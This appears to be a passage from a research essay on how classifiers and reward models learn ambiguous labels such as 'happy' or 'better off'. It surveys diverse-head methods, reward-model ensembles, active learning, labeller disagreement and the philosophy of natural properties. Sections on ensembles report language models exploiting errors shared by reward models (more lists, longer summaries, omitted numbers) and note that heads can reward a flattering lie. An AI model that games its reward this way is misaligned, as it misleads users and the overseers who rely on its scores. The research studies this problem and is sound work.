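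This caution can make learning much slower. Suppose the correct rule requires some unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no features to be present. A learner that may guess can find the rule after at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need to output "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the correct hypothesis is on the list. Suppose the labeller thinks that happy people must both feel good and live decently, but the learner has only the four rules about smiling and pleasure. All four rules classify a wrongdoer who smiles and feels pleased as "happy", so the learner confidently gives the wrong answer.

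With yes-or-no labels, the simple method can't even show that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. It requests a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so either label will match at least one of them. To detect a missing reading, a developer would need to check some of the cases on which all the hypotheses agree.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) proposed research on "inductive ambiguity identification", which means detecting when the training data leave a classification open and asking a person only then. In their version of the tank story, all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American tanks under cloud. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would ask about an American tank in sunshine. According to the LessWrong page *inductive ambiguity*, a person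 in the learner's place could also ask in words which category was meant.

Taylor and colleagues saw KWIK as only a starting point, because efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the correct hypothesis had to be in the set. They wanted a learner that would also notice patterns that none of its hypotheses fit. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) had already extended the framework to some cases where the correct hypothesis is missing. But Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels this requires can grow exponentially with the number of input features, even when all the hypotheses are linear.

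Methods such as DivDis and ACE can generate hypotheses without anyone writing them down, and disagreement between these hypotheses can show when to ask for clarification. But if no classifier head has learned the moral reading of "happy", the heads may all agree about a cheerful wrongdoer, and nothing would prompt a question about that case.

### When more data cannot help

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the limit can lie in the data rather than the learner. They study labelled data from several environments, such as photographs from weddings, offices and shops. In their model, the right features predict the label the same way in every environment. Each spurious feature equals μ times the label plus random noise, where μ can differ between environments. If smiles were the spurious feature, μ would measure how closely smiling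 follows the label "happy" in each place.

A learner can then look for features whose relation to the label doesn't change. But if μ is the same in every environment, the smile's relation to the label is as stable as pleasure's. Zhou and colleagues prove that in this case no amount of data is enough to identify the right features. The proof covers only linear relations with normally distributed noise, but the photographs of pleased smilers pose the same problem.

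In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, increasing their measure of the difference between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of the right features that the learner found from 20% to 100%. In a separate test, ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%. The gains aren't directly comparable because the starting points differ, but the researchers advise collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more of the same. In their model, one sufficient condition for identifying the right features requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features. Under an unproved assumption about computational difficulty, they also show that finding the right features may take impractically long even when the data do identify them.

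For "happy", photographs from shops would help in this way only if someone labelled them, which means deciding whether a polite smile counts. The environments must also differ in whatever distinguishes one reading from another. If everyone who feels good in the wedding, office and shop photographs also lives decently, no calculation on those photographs could show whether a moral reading remains to be found.

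## Do the methods work on reward models and language models that judge welfare?

Photographs contain little evidence about whether people are satisfied with their lives or treat others decently, but text can describe both. Developers already train models to judge text as people would. A reward model scores a chatbot's possible answers by predicting how much people will like each one. Developers use the scores to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several answers.

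The training data are usually pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked one as better. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices.

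Labels such as "better" and "more helpful" are as ambiguous as "happy". Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend. One answer is kind and suggests a sensible way to make up, while the other is curt and useless. Annotators prefer the first, but "better" could mean that it makes the person feel better now or leaves them better off next month. An answer that comforts the person with a flattering lie would be a cross case, where the two meanings disagree.

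Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models are underspecified. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, then turned each into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. On held-out preferences between summaries, the 25 medium-sized reward models were almost equally accurate (mean 69.3%, standard deviation 0.7 points). But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements are probably mistakes rather than rival meanings, since the models got about three in ten held-out pairs wrong.

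### Datasets whose labels come close to welfare

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements. One part concerns utilitarianism, the theory that we should make everyone's well-being as high as possible. Annotators wrote short situations and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, eating a sour apple ranks as more pleasant than eating a sour laundry capsule.

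Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, used silent clips of about 14 seconds each from Reddit and Instagram. For Video Cognitive Empathy, annotators selected which of 27 emotions a clip made them feel. One clip amused 79% of its annotators, surprised 21% and made 7% feel empathic pain. For Video to Valence, annotators compared how pleasant two clips were.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Size | Treatment of disagreement |
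|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, utilitarianism part | Which situation is more pleasant for the person in it | About 23,000 pairs | Seven people ranked each pair again, and a set stayed in if a majority agreed with every ranking |
| Video Cognitive Empathy | Which emotions the clip made them feel, and how strongly | 61,046 clips | All answers kept, about 13 per clip |
| Video to Valence | Which clip other annotators would find more pleasant | 26,670 clips, about 16,000 rankings | A pair stayed in if at least eight of nine people agreed |

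All three sets of instructions are about feelings, so they rule out life satisfaction, fulfilled desires and objective goods such as knowledge as meanings of the label. They differ in whose feelings count. A viewer may enjoy a clip of a skateboarder falling over, but a text about the same fall would rank low in ETHICS, where the label concerns the person who falls.

The instructions for Video to Valence combine several questions. They ask which clip other annotators would find more pleasant, tell people who are uncertain to use their own opinion, and suggest imagining being there. The answer options also use the word "preferring", and people can prefer to watch something unpleasant. Mazeika and colleagues describe the labels in both datasets as self-reports, but that description fits the emotion labels much better than the rankings.

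Labels can fit a reading even when the instructions rule it out as the intended meaning. Eating a laundry capsule is worse than eating a sour apple in terms of pleasure, desires and health, so this pair can't show which theory of welfare a model has learned. Both ranked datasets also exclude pairs that divided their annotators, which probably removed many cross cases.

Some cross cases are almost impossible to write in the first-person style of the published ETHICS examples. For instance, hedonism and desire theories disagree about a contented wife who doesn't know that her husband is unfaithful, but a narrator who mentions the affair must know about it.

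The videos offer some evidence that closely related affect labels can rank the same clips differently. Mazeika and colleagues tried to predict the pleasantness rankings from how much "joy" annotators had reported for each clip. The predictions were right for 51% of pairs, which is about chance. With all 27 emotions, accuracy rose to 89.6%. They conclude that the mere presence of positive emotions is not enough to predict degrees of pleasantness. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one positive emotion by itself, and many clips may have pleased people through amusement or calm without any joy. The result does suggest that a developer shouldn't swap a "joy" label for a "pleasant" one.

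A model can also look wrong because people judge it by an interpretation that its labels ruled out. The labels in the utilitarianism pairs recorded how pleasant a situation was for the person in it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a model trained on these pairs scored "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident, and they took this as a failure to appreciate scale. The ranking could be right by the labels' standard, since a person who dies with everyone else may suffer less than one who survives a crash. But the same model preferred winning $100,000 to winning $101,000, so the ranking may have been another mistake.

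A developer also can't rely on a single model's confidence to find the disputed cases. Using a different part of ETHICS, about right and wrong, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models' confidence was lower on stories that readers had disagreed about. The area under the curve was 0.69 for the best of three models and below 0.6 for the other two, where 0.5 is chance.

### HyRe: many heads and a few labels from one user

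Two of the creators of DivDis later worked on HyRe ("hypothesis reweighting"), a method for reward models. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* that training data often pools preferences from annotators with conflicting ideas of a good answer. HyRe trains many heads on these pooled preferences, then uses a few labels from one user to decide how much weight to give each head.

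HyRe relies on random differences between its heads, whereas DivDis trains its heads to disagree. Each HyRe head adds the output of a small trainable network to that of a small random network that never changes. On the training pairs, the trainable part learns to compensate for the random part. Because each head has a different random part, each learns a different correction, and the heads can give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. In early experiments, the researchers found that training heads directly to disagree often made them diverse but inaccurate. They admit that they have no general guarantee against all the heads learning the same thing.

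When a user supplies some labelled pairs, head k gets the weight

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

where Lₖ is the number of those pairs that the head gets wrong, and the sum runs over all the heads. Suppose a user marks which answer in each of five pairs would leave them better off, and three heads make 0, 2 and 4 mistakes. Their weights are 87%, 12% and 2%. Each extra mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7. If the five pairs contain no cross cases and all the heads get them right, the weights stay equal and the labels have taught the system nothing about this user.

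A revised version of the paper reports tests on RewardBench, a collection of preference datasets covering chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers added heads to existing reward models with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The table shows average accuracy, and its label counts are per dataset.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
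|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The gains are small. With one label, the smaller model did worse than the original, and with five it was only 0.1 points better. The last column uses the test answers to set the weights, so no user could match its scores, but it shows that the heads contained more useful variety than could be identified with ten labels. Over a wider set of 32 personalisation tasks, which included explanations for readers of different ages and the preferences of invented people, the paper reports that accuracy improved by 20% overall.

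Another of its experiments comes closer to rival readings of "better". It uses two sets of human preferences, one about which answer is more helpful and one about which is less harmful.

| Reward model | Accuracy on "helpful" | Accuracy on "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on "helpful" | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Trained further on "harmless" | 32.1% | 73.3% |
| HyRe heads with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
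| HyRe reweighted for "helpful" | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe reweighted for "harmless" | 64.2% | 57.7% |

The model trained on "helpful" scored far below 50% on "harmless", and vice versa, so the two labels must conflict on many pairs. Reweighting the heads helped, but for each label it closed only about 30% of the gap between equal weights and the model trained on that label. The comparison isn't fair, because training those models takes far more labels than reweighting, but it suggests that the heads captured only part of what annotators meant by "harmless". Reweighting can only mix existing heads, so it can't recover a meaning that no mixture of them expresses.

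The heads disagreed a great deal even though they weren't trained to. On one test of whether a reward model prefers refusals to offensive requests, one head got every pair right and another got every pair wrong. Averaged over 21 test sets, the gap between the best and worst head was 73 points. After 20 labels, the weights were still spread over the equivalent of 43 of the 100 heads, so HyRe usually matched a preference with a blend of many heads rather than a single one. Lee, Williams and colleagues judge heads by accuracy, which doesn't show what makes a response score as "better" on any of them. A developer looking for readings of "better off" could therefore use HyRe to get varied heads with little computation, but someone would still have to find out what each head responds to.

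### Errors that every reward model shares

Developers also combine reward models in ordinary ensembles, hoping that a bad answer will not get a high score from all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this helps up to a point. They used their largest reward models to choose the best of many summaries, then used a bigger one to compare the winners with ordinary summaries. The winners beat the ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by five built on the same language model, and 90% when chosen by five built on different language models.

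But when they trained language models against the ensembles, the models' outputs changed in ways that all the members rewarded. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training, roughly 50% of the models' answers did. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied far more from the original text. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

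Their explanation is that ensembles can show uncertainty about borderline cases but tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike the training data, where every member may make the same mistake. The members of each ensemble differed only in their seeds, so these failures resemble those of the ordinary networks that all relied on the digit in Collages. The failures don't show that heads trained to disagree would fail too. A developer could use the list-filled answers as unlabelled data and train a second head to reject some of them, but such answers become common only after a language model has started to exploit the first reward model.

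*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why comparing the members' scores cannot solve the problem. It treats each judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Suppose three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9. The true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may be 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases. If all the judges overrated every answer by the same amount, the best one would still win. The dangerous errors raise some answers' scores and lower others', which can change which answer wins. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such errors when all the judges share them.

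If every head scored answers by how comforting they are, all the heads would give a flattering lie a very high score. Their agreement would look the same as if they had all correctly scored answers by how much better off they would leave the person.

Afrin and Shihab also estimate how much separate information a group of judges provides. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

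J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers measured errors against the scores of another model. That model's own mistakes make it look as if all the judges share an error.

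Ensembles still helped a little. Five judges together picked correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge when choosing the best of up to 32 answers to school maths problems. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee for ensembles of unbiased reward models, but the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that models share because developers tuned them from the same base model.

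Researchers can check answers to maths problems against known solutions, but they have no such outside check for welfare judgements until somebody chooses a meaning of "better off". In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the choice of check mattered even for judgements of general quality. Scores from two outside models of different families had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests, so the models tended slightly to rank answers to those requests in opposite orders.

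### Naming the readings in words

A developer can tell a language model directly which reading is intended. Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rate how pleasant activities were from 1 to 10. Their prompt included a few rated examples, such as a walk in the park, rated 7. Without further training, GPT-3 put 73.7% of the ordinary test pairs in the right order. A developer could request another reading by replacing "pleasant" with "satisfying" or "good for the person", then look for situations where the ratings differ. This requires a list of readings, but a language model could help write it.

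In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated a similar process for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each with a short program that checks whether a text fits the pattern. Statistical tests then check whether a pattern tends to occur with a particular label, first in one part of the data and then in another.

Even when the labels contain a pattern, a trained classifier might not rely on it, so UNMASK tests for that separately. A language model makes small edits that remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then becomes clearly less confident in the label that usually goes with the pattern, it was relying on the pattern.

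The researchers first used sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns. A classifier called BERT relied on nine of them, and another called RoBERTa relied on six. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were strongly associated with contradiction, but neither classifier relied on this pattern.

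The result for film reviews is harder to interpret. UNMASK found ten word patterns in each of two collections of reviews labelled positive or negative. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough to test, and the classifiers relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because reviews express positive opinions through words of praise, so relying on those words is not a shortcut. But the edits had to keep the review's opinion the same, so removing one word of praise probably meant adding another. The test could hardly have shown whether the classifiers relied on praise in general.

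The rule that an edit must keep the correct label causes a deeper problem for "happy", because the correct label depends on what the word means. Suppose a text describes the shop assistant smiling politely, and an edit removes the smile. The edit changes the correct label if "happy" means "smiling", but not if it means "feeling pleasure". Someone using UNMASK therefore has to know the right reading before the method can separate shortcuts from features that matter. Someone looking for rival readings would have to drop this rule, edit one feature at a time, and record which classifiers change their answers.

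Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for patterns in the preference pairs of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In the safety section, apologetic refusals were almost perfectly associated with the preferred answer. In another section, length and formatting predicted many of the rejected answers. The researchers did not test whether any reward model relied on these patterns. An apologetic refusal may also be close to what the annotators wanted when a request was dangerous. In a section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the section had no such patterns or their programs could not express them.

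### What each approach can miss

Training heads to disagree can uncover a reading that nobody has thought of, but only if the network has features for it and the unlabelled data contain cross cases. A developer who instead lists readings in words can include "feels good and lives decently" and apply it to a cheerful wrongdoer even if no head has learned anything about conduct, but the list will omit any reading that neither people nor language models have put into words.

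UNMASK gives a rare measure of what the verbal approach misses. One of its datasets consists of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, in which annotators had also marked mentions of eight groups of people, such as women and Muslims. The patterns that UNMASK selected covered six of the eight groups but missed "male" and "female". A simpler method, which picked the ten single words most closely tied to a label, found only insults and none of the groups. Six out of eight is a good result, but these groups have names that a program can search for. Readings of "better off" would be harder, because Ravuru and Srivastava's programs can't express patterns that depend on meaning, such as whether a life story describes fulfilled desires.

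A language model, instead of a program, could apply such a reading, but it would be another learned judge with its own errors. Asking several language models to list readings might add little if they learned from similar texts. They would probably all name pleasure, desires and objective goods, because philosophers have written about these for decades, and they might all omit the same less familiar reading.

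The two approaches could partly check each other. For each named reading, a developer could write a few cross cases and see whether any head gives the matching answers. A language model could also read texts on which two heads disagree and suggest a description of the difference, which the developer would then test on new texts. A head that fits no description might still follow a reading that has no name.

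None of these groups trained disagreeing classifiers on judgements of welfare. The Hendrycks and Mazeika groups had suitable labels but trained ordinary models on them, and HyRe's heads learned from general preferences. The ETHICS pairs could serve as labelled data for a first experiment. For the unlabelled data, researchers would need to write new pairs in the third person, such as a cheerful woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful and a slightly less cheerful one whose husband is faithful. Annotators could rank each pair separately for pleasure, fulfilled desires and objective goods, and the researchers would keep the rankings hidden until they had trained the heads.

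## How is one classifier chosen, and is the choice about welfare?

A developer who has trained several heads but needs a single classifier has to pick one. DivDis does this in its disambiguation stage, which takes only a few extra labels. The procedure assumes that one of the heads is right, which is safe when classifying birds but doubtful for "better off".

### Spending labels where the heads disagree

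For every unlabelled photograph x, the program adds up the differences between the heads' predictions:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|

The program ranks the photographs by the total difference between the heads' probabilities, and a person labels those at the top. The program then measures each head's accuracy on these labels and keeps the most accurate head. Suppose a smile head gives the shop assistant a 0.95 probability of being happy and a pleasure head gives her 0.1. The difference is 0.85, so she ranks far above a delighted customer to whom the heads give 0.95 and 0.97. If the person labels her "not happy", the program keeps the pleasure head.

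On the images that pair a digit with a vehicle, Lee and colleagues needed only one label to find the better of two heads. Labelling random images also worked, but took up to 32 labels. An advantage of random labelling is that people can do it before the heads are trained.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two ways of correcting an ordinary network on the bird and celebrity photographs. One added a few labelled cross cases to the training data, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with four labels did better than either method with 128. It needs fewer labels because one informative label can decide between two finished rules, while a network that still has to learn the right rule needs many examples. But DivDis had already used a large set of unlabelled images that contained cross cases, so the label counts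 cover only part of the data each method needs.

A theorem gives the number of random labels that is always enough. Suppose there are N heads, and the best head's error rate is lower than the second-best head's by Δ. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels identify the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to stray from the true average. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head comes out ahead. For any one head, the chance of a larger deviation is at most 2 × exp(−mΔ²/2). Adding up this chance over N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

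With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 36 labels. With 20 heads it gives 54, so adding heads requires few extra labels. Shrinking the gap requires many more. If the smile head and the pleasure head differ on only one photograph in ten, their error rates can differ by at most 0.1, and with a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 877 labels.

This is a worst-case figure. If both heads follow their readings exactly and the labeller is consistent, one cross case is enough to choose between them, and 29 random photographs have a 95% chance of including one. Labelling the most disputed photographs should usually be quicker, although the theorem doesn't cover it because those photographs aren't a random sample. They may also be too similar to distinguish some heads. If they all show polite smiles, a head that follows "pleased" and a head that follows "smiling and pleased" will get the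 same score.

### Looking at what a head responds to

Researchers can use heat maps to choose between heads without any new labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. On a training image of a digit and a vehicle, both heads gave the same label, but the first head's map highlighted the digit and the second's highlighted the vehicle. The researchers knew that the vehicle was the intended feature, so one image was enough to choose the second head. If a dataset already has outlines around the relevant objects, a program could compare the heat maps with those outlines.

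But the digit and the vehicle occupy separate halves of the picture. For photographs of people, the maps for a smile head and a pleasure head might both highlight the mouth and eyes, because a heat map shows which parts of an image affect a head's output but not how the head interprets them. The maps would be more useful for rejecting heads. If a head's map highlights the shop counter, the developer can discard that head without deciding what "happy" means.

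### Why one model's uncertainty is a poor guide

Active learning means choosing which inputs people should label. The usual approach trains a single model and asks people to label the inputs on which it is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fails when the model has learned a spurious feature.

Their simplest example has points with two features. One determines the label and the other only correlates with it. A classifier trained on a few such points draws a tilted boundary that depends on both features, and it is uncertain about points near that boundary. Many of the points it gets wrong lie far from the boundary, in a region where it had little training data. Because the classifier is confident about those points, people are asked to label points near the boundary instead, most of which it already gets right.

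A smile detector has the same problem with the shop assistant. If it gives "happy" a probability of 0.95, the entropy is only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a blurred face at 0.5, so a developer choosing by entropy would pay to label the blurred face. If two heads gave the shop assistant 0.95 and 0.1, ranking by disagreement would put her near the top of the list, even though each head is confident. Disagreement can therefore reveal cases that one model's uncertainty misses, but only if some head has learned a different rule.

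Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information about where the data came from, such as the camera or the region. They average the model's uncertainty over each source and request labels from the sources with the highest averages. They tested this on 4,000 images of coloured digits from four sources, with the usual link between colour and label reversed in the smallest source. Reaching a worst-group accuracy of 70% took 736 labels when they requested labels for the most uncertain individual images, but 106 when they requested labels for images from the most uncertain source. Both methods beat random selection, which never reached 60%.

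The advantage shrank when the researchers mixed the sources, because the source then gave less information about the images. For "happy", a developer could treat shops, weddings and passport offices as sources. But a network whose output doesn't depend on pleasure would classify polite smiles as confidently as pleased ones, and the average for the shops might not differ noticeably from the others.

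### When the labellers disagree

A bird's species doesn't depend on what the labellers think, so a DNA test could prove them all wrong. But two labellers can know every fact about the contented spouse's marriage, including the partner's secret infidelity, and still disagree about whether the spouse is doing well, because they hold different views of welfare.

Suppose ten people label descriptions of lives. Six are hedonists and four judge by fulfilled desires. One head follows the hedonists' view and the other follows the desire view. The developer collects the ten people's votes on 16 descriptions on which the heads disagree, and takes the majority answer each time. The hedonist head scores 100% and the desire head 0%, even though each vote was only six to four. If two hedonists switched to the desire view, the scores would be reversed.

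To save money, the developer might ask one randomly chosen labeller about each description. The hedonist head would then win about 72% of the time, the desire head would win 14% of the time, and they would tie the rest of the time. If one person instead labelled all 16 descriptions, the desire head would have a 40% chance of winning, so the selected classifier would depend on how the developer divided the work.

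When labellers hold more than two views, the majority can favour a head that few of them agree with. Suppose four of the ten labellers are hedonists, three are desire theorists and three judge by an objective list, and there is a head for each view.

| Is this person doing well? | Four hedonists | Three desire theorists | Three objective-list theorists | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented spouse with a secretly unfaithful partner | yes | no | no | no, 6 to 4 |
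| Unhappy achiever | no | yes | yes | yes, 6 to 4 |
| Cheerful person in severe poverty with adapted preferences | yes | yes | no | yes, 7 to 3 |
| Answers that match the majority | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | |

The developer would keep the desire head, which has a perfect score, although seven of the ten labellers reject its theory. The head for the largest group has the lowest score. Desire theorists win every vote here because one of the other groups always votes with them.

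A fourth case is someone whose only wish is to set a record for counting blades of grass, and who sets it but gets no pleasure from it. The desire theorists say this person is doing well, and the other seven labellers say no. The majority's answers are now no, yes, yes and no, a set that matches none of the three theories and that no labeller gave. The desire head and the objective-list head tie, each matching three of the majority's four answers.

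Real labellers are probably less consistent. The vignette studies of the nurse and the abusive uncle suggest that some people change their standard from case to case.

### One head or several?

There are good reasons to select one head anyway. A developer often has a definite purpose, like the psychologist who wants "happy" to mean a feeling, and can label the disputed cases by that meaning without holding a vote. Some disagreement between labellers is carelessness, which a majority vote removes. And a system that has to decide which of two people to help needs an answer. A single head at least follows one rule, whereas a blend may follow a different reading in each case.

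Keeping several heads makes the most sense when the labellers disagree for reasons they would stand by. Daniels and colleagues suggest that developers could use the whole set of classifiers to estimate uncertainty better. A system could then answer when the heads agree and refer cases where they disagree, such as the deceived spouse, to a person.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) tested a related design on hate speech, another label people disagree about. They gave each labeller a separate head, trained only on that person's labels. One dataset had 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, each labelled by the same six people. The other had 27,665 social media posts and 18 labellers, with at least three labels per post.

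The models with separate heads predicted the majority label about as well as the best single-headed models, and were much better at predicting which posts would divide the labellers. The program also chose which posts to have labelled next, and sometimes by which labellers. Performance levelled off after about 30% of the available labels had been used. In one case, the model's score for predicting the majority label was by then 94% of its score with all the labels.

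Each of these heads learns from one person's labels, whereas the heads in DivDis all learn from the same labels. If ten people label only photographs of pleased smilers, their labels are identical, and training a separate head for each person reveals nothing about how they differ. The heads can reflect the labellers' disagreements only after somebody has found cases that divide them. A developer could therefore use DivDis or ACE to find disputed cases, then record each labeller's answer instead of only the majority answer. In the table, the answers about the spouse and the person in poverty are enough to sort all ten labellers into their three groups. Each labeller could then have the head that fits them, much as HyRe reweights its heads for each user.

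Wang and Plank note that their design needs a record of who gave each label, and that labellers must stay long enough to be modelled. They also leave open whether the predicted disagreements would match those of other people. Hiring ten new labellers could change the size of the groups and which views have a head.

Even a perfect record of the groups doesn't settle whose view the system should act on. The labels are evidence of what people think about welfare. If there is a correct theory of welfare, most labellers may be wrong about it, and a head they all agree with would be wrong too. If there isn't one, the developer still has to choose between the groups on some basis other than accuracy.

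### Rules that fit the data but that nobody means

All of this assumes that each head follows a reading, but many rules that fit the labels match nothing people mean. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". In his definition, reproduced on the web page *Goodman's original definition of grue*, things examined before a certain time t are grue if they are green, and all other things are grue if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

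The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on the words we start from. Goodman also defined "bleen", with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise".

Neural networks can learn rules like this. An example is the head that detects smiles in studio photographs but reverses its answer for phone photographs. Its rule depends on the camera in the same way that Goodman's depends on the time.

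In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, David Lewis (1983) argues that some properties are more natural than others, and that this makes them more eligible to be what we mean. On this view, "green" is a better candidate than "grue" because it is more natural. He argues that people's behaviour alone can't fix what they mean, because a perverse interpretation can assign the wrong meaning at one point and make up for it at another.

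Lewis uses Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if any of the numbers is above some limit. A pupil who has only added numbers below the limit has done nothing that rules out quadding. According to Lewis, the pupil means addition because it is more natural, so it "can win by default". A person could intend to quadd, but would have to say or think something that outweighs addition's greater naturalness.

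*Natural Properties*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a simplified version of the theory. In this version, the best interpretation of a language balances making the sentences people firmly assert true with assigning natural properties to their words. If two interpretations tie for best, the meaning is indeterminate.

Applied to classifiers, this would count strongly against the studio-and-phone rule. It would help less in choosing between the readings that people dispute. Smiling, feeling pleasure and being satisfied with one's life all seem much more natural than that rule, and there is no agreed way to rank them. The ranking may even depend on other philosophical disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dualists, who think the mind isn't physical, may regard some conscious states as perfectly natural properties. For them, pleasure could be a far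 more eligible meaning than smiling.

People also don't always mean something natural. The encyclopedia gives "being a cappuccino" as an example of a rather unnatural property, but people use the word "cappuccino" without difficulty. "Feels good and lives decently" joins two quite different conditions, which may make it less natural than "feels good", but about one participant in five chose such a definition of "happy". A developer who discarded every unnatural rule might discard what those people mean. Many philosophers also reject the idea that some properties are more natural than others, because they think these differences reflect human interests and not the world itself.

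Daniels and colleagues make a similar assumption that is easier to measure. A network represents each photograph as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar photographs lie close together. ACE's definite labels push the boundary between "happy" and "not happy" into regions with few photographs. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions, so ACE should find separate concepts rather than blends of them. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which is roughly that different learners tend to form the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised.

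A gap between groups of examples can sometimes mark a natural boundary, as with cats and dogs, since few animals fall in between. But the density of examples depends on which ones someone has collected, and naturalness, as Lewis understands it, does not. A developer who adds thousands of half-smiles fills the gap between smiling and not smiling without changing what a smile is. Life satisfaction may have no gap at all, because people can be satisfied to any degree.

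Preferring boundaries in low-density regions can also select a rule that doesn't match what anyone means by "happy". Studio and phone photographs may form two well-separated groups, so a rule that treats them differently can have its boundary in an almost empty region. Daniels and colleagues cite DivDis's weaker results on realistic datasets as support for their approach, but ACE also differs from DivDis in how much disagreement it requires, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the density assumption. None of the datasets had labels for welfare.

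### Two theories with the same verdicts

Even a head that matches a reading perfectly may not settle which theory of well-being is right. *Classifying theories of welfare* (2013) argues that the usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories is confusing. It recommends two separate classifications, one based on which things make up a person's welfare and the other on why they do.

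Lin (2015), in *Monism and pluralism*, also distinguishes theories by how they explain why things are good for you. A monist thinks that all things that are good for you in themselves are good for the same reason, and a pluralist denies this. Suppose a monist and a pluralist both think that only pleasure, knowledge and friendship are good for people in themselves. The monist says all three are good because any fully informed person would want them, while the pluralist says each is good for its own reason. If every possible fully informed person would want exactly these things, each as much as the pluralist thinks it matters, the two agree about how good every possible life is for the person living it.

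Their theories give every input the same label, so no classifier can distinguish them. Any head has the same error rate on both, and no collection, however varied, contains a cross case for DivDis, D-BAT or ACE to use. A developer could ask labellers to explain their verdicts and train a model on the explanations, but those would be a different label from the verdicts.

Many theories agree about actual cases but disagree about some possible ones. "Charged" and "charged and not a talking donkey" apply to the same real objects, so no photograph could separate them, but a story about a charged talking donkey would. Hedonism and a desire theory would agree in a world where people wanted only pleasure, and a written description of someone with other wishes would be a cross case. Two theories are impossible to separate by example only if they agree about all possible cases. Lewis would go further,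 because he identified a property with the set of all its possible instances. On his view, the monist and the pluralist would be ascribing the same property to people who are doing well, and would disagree only about how to explain it.

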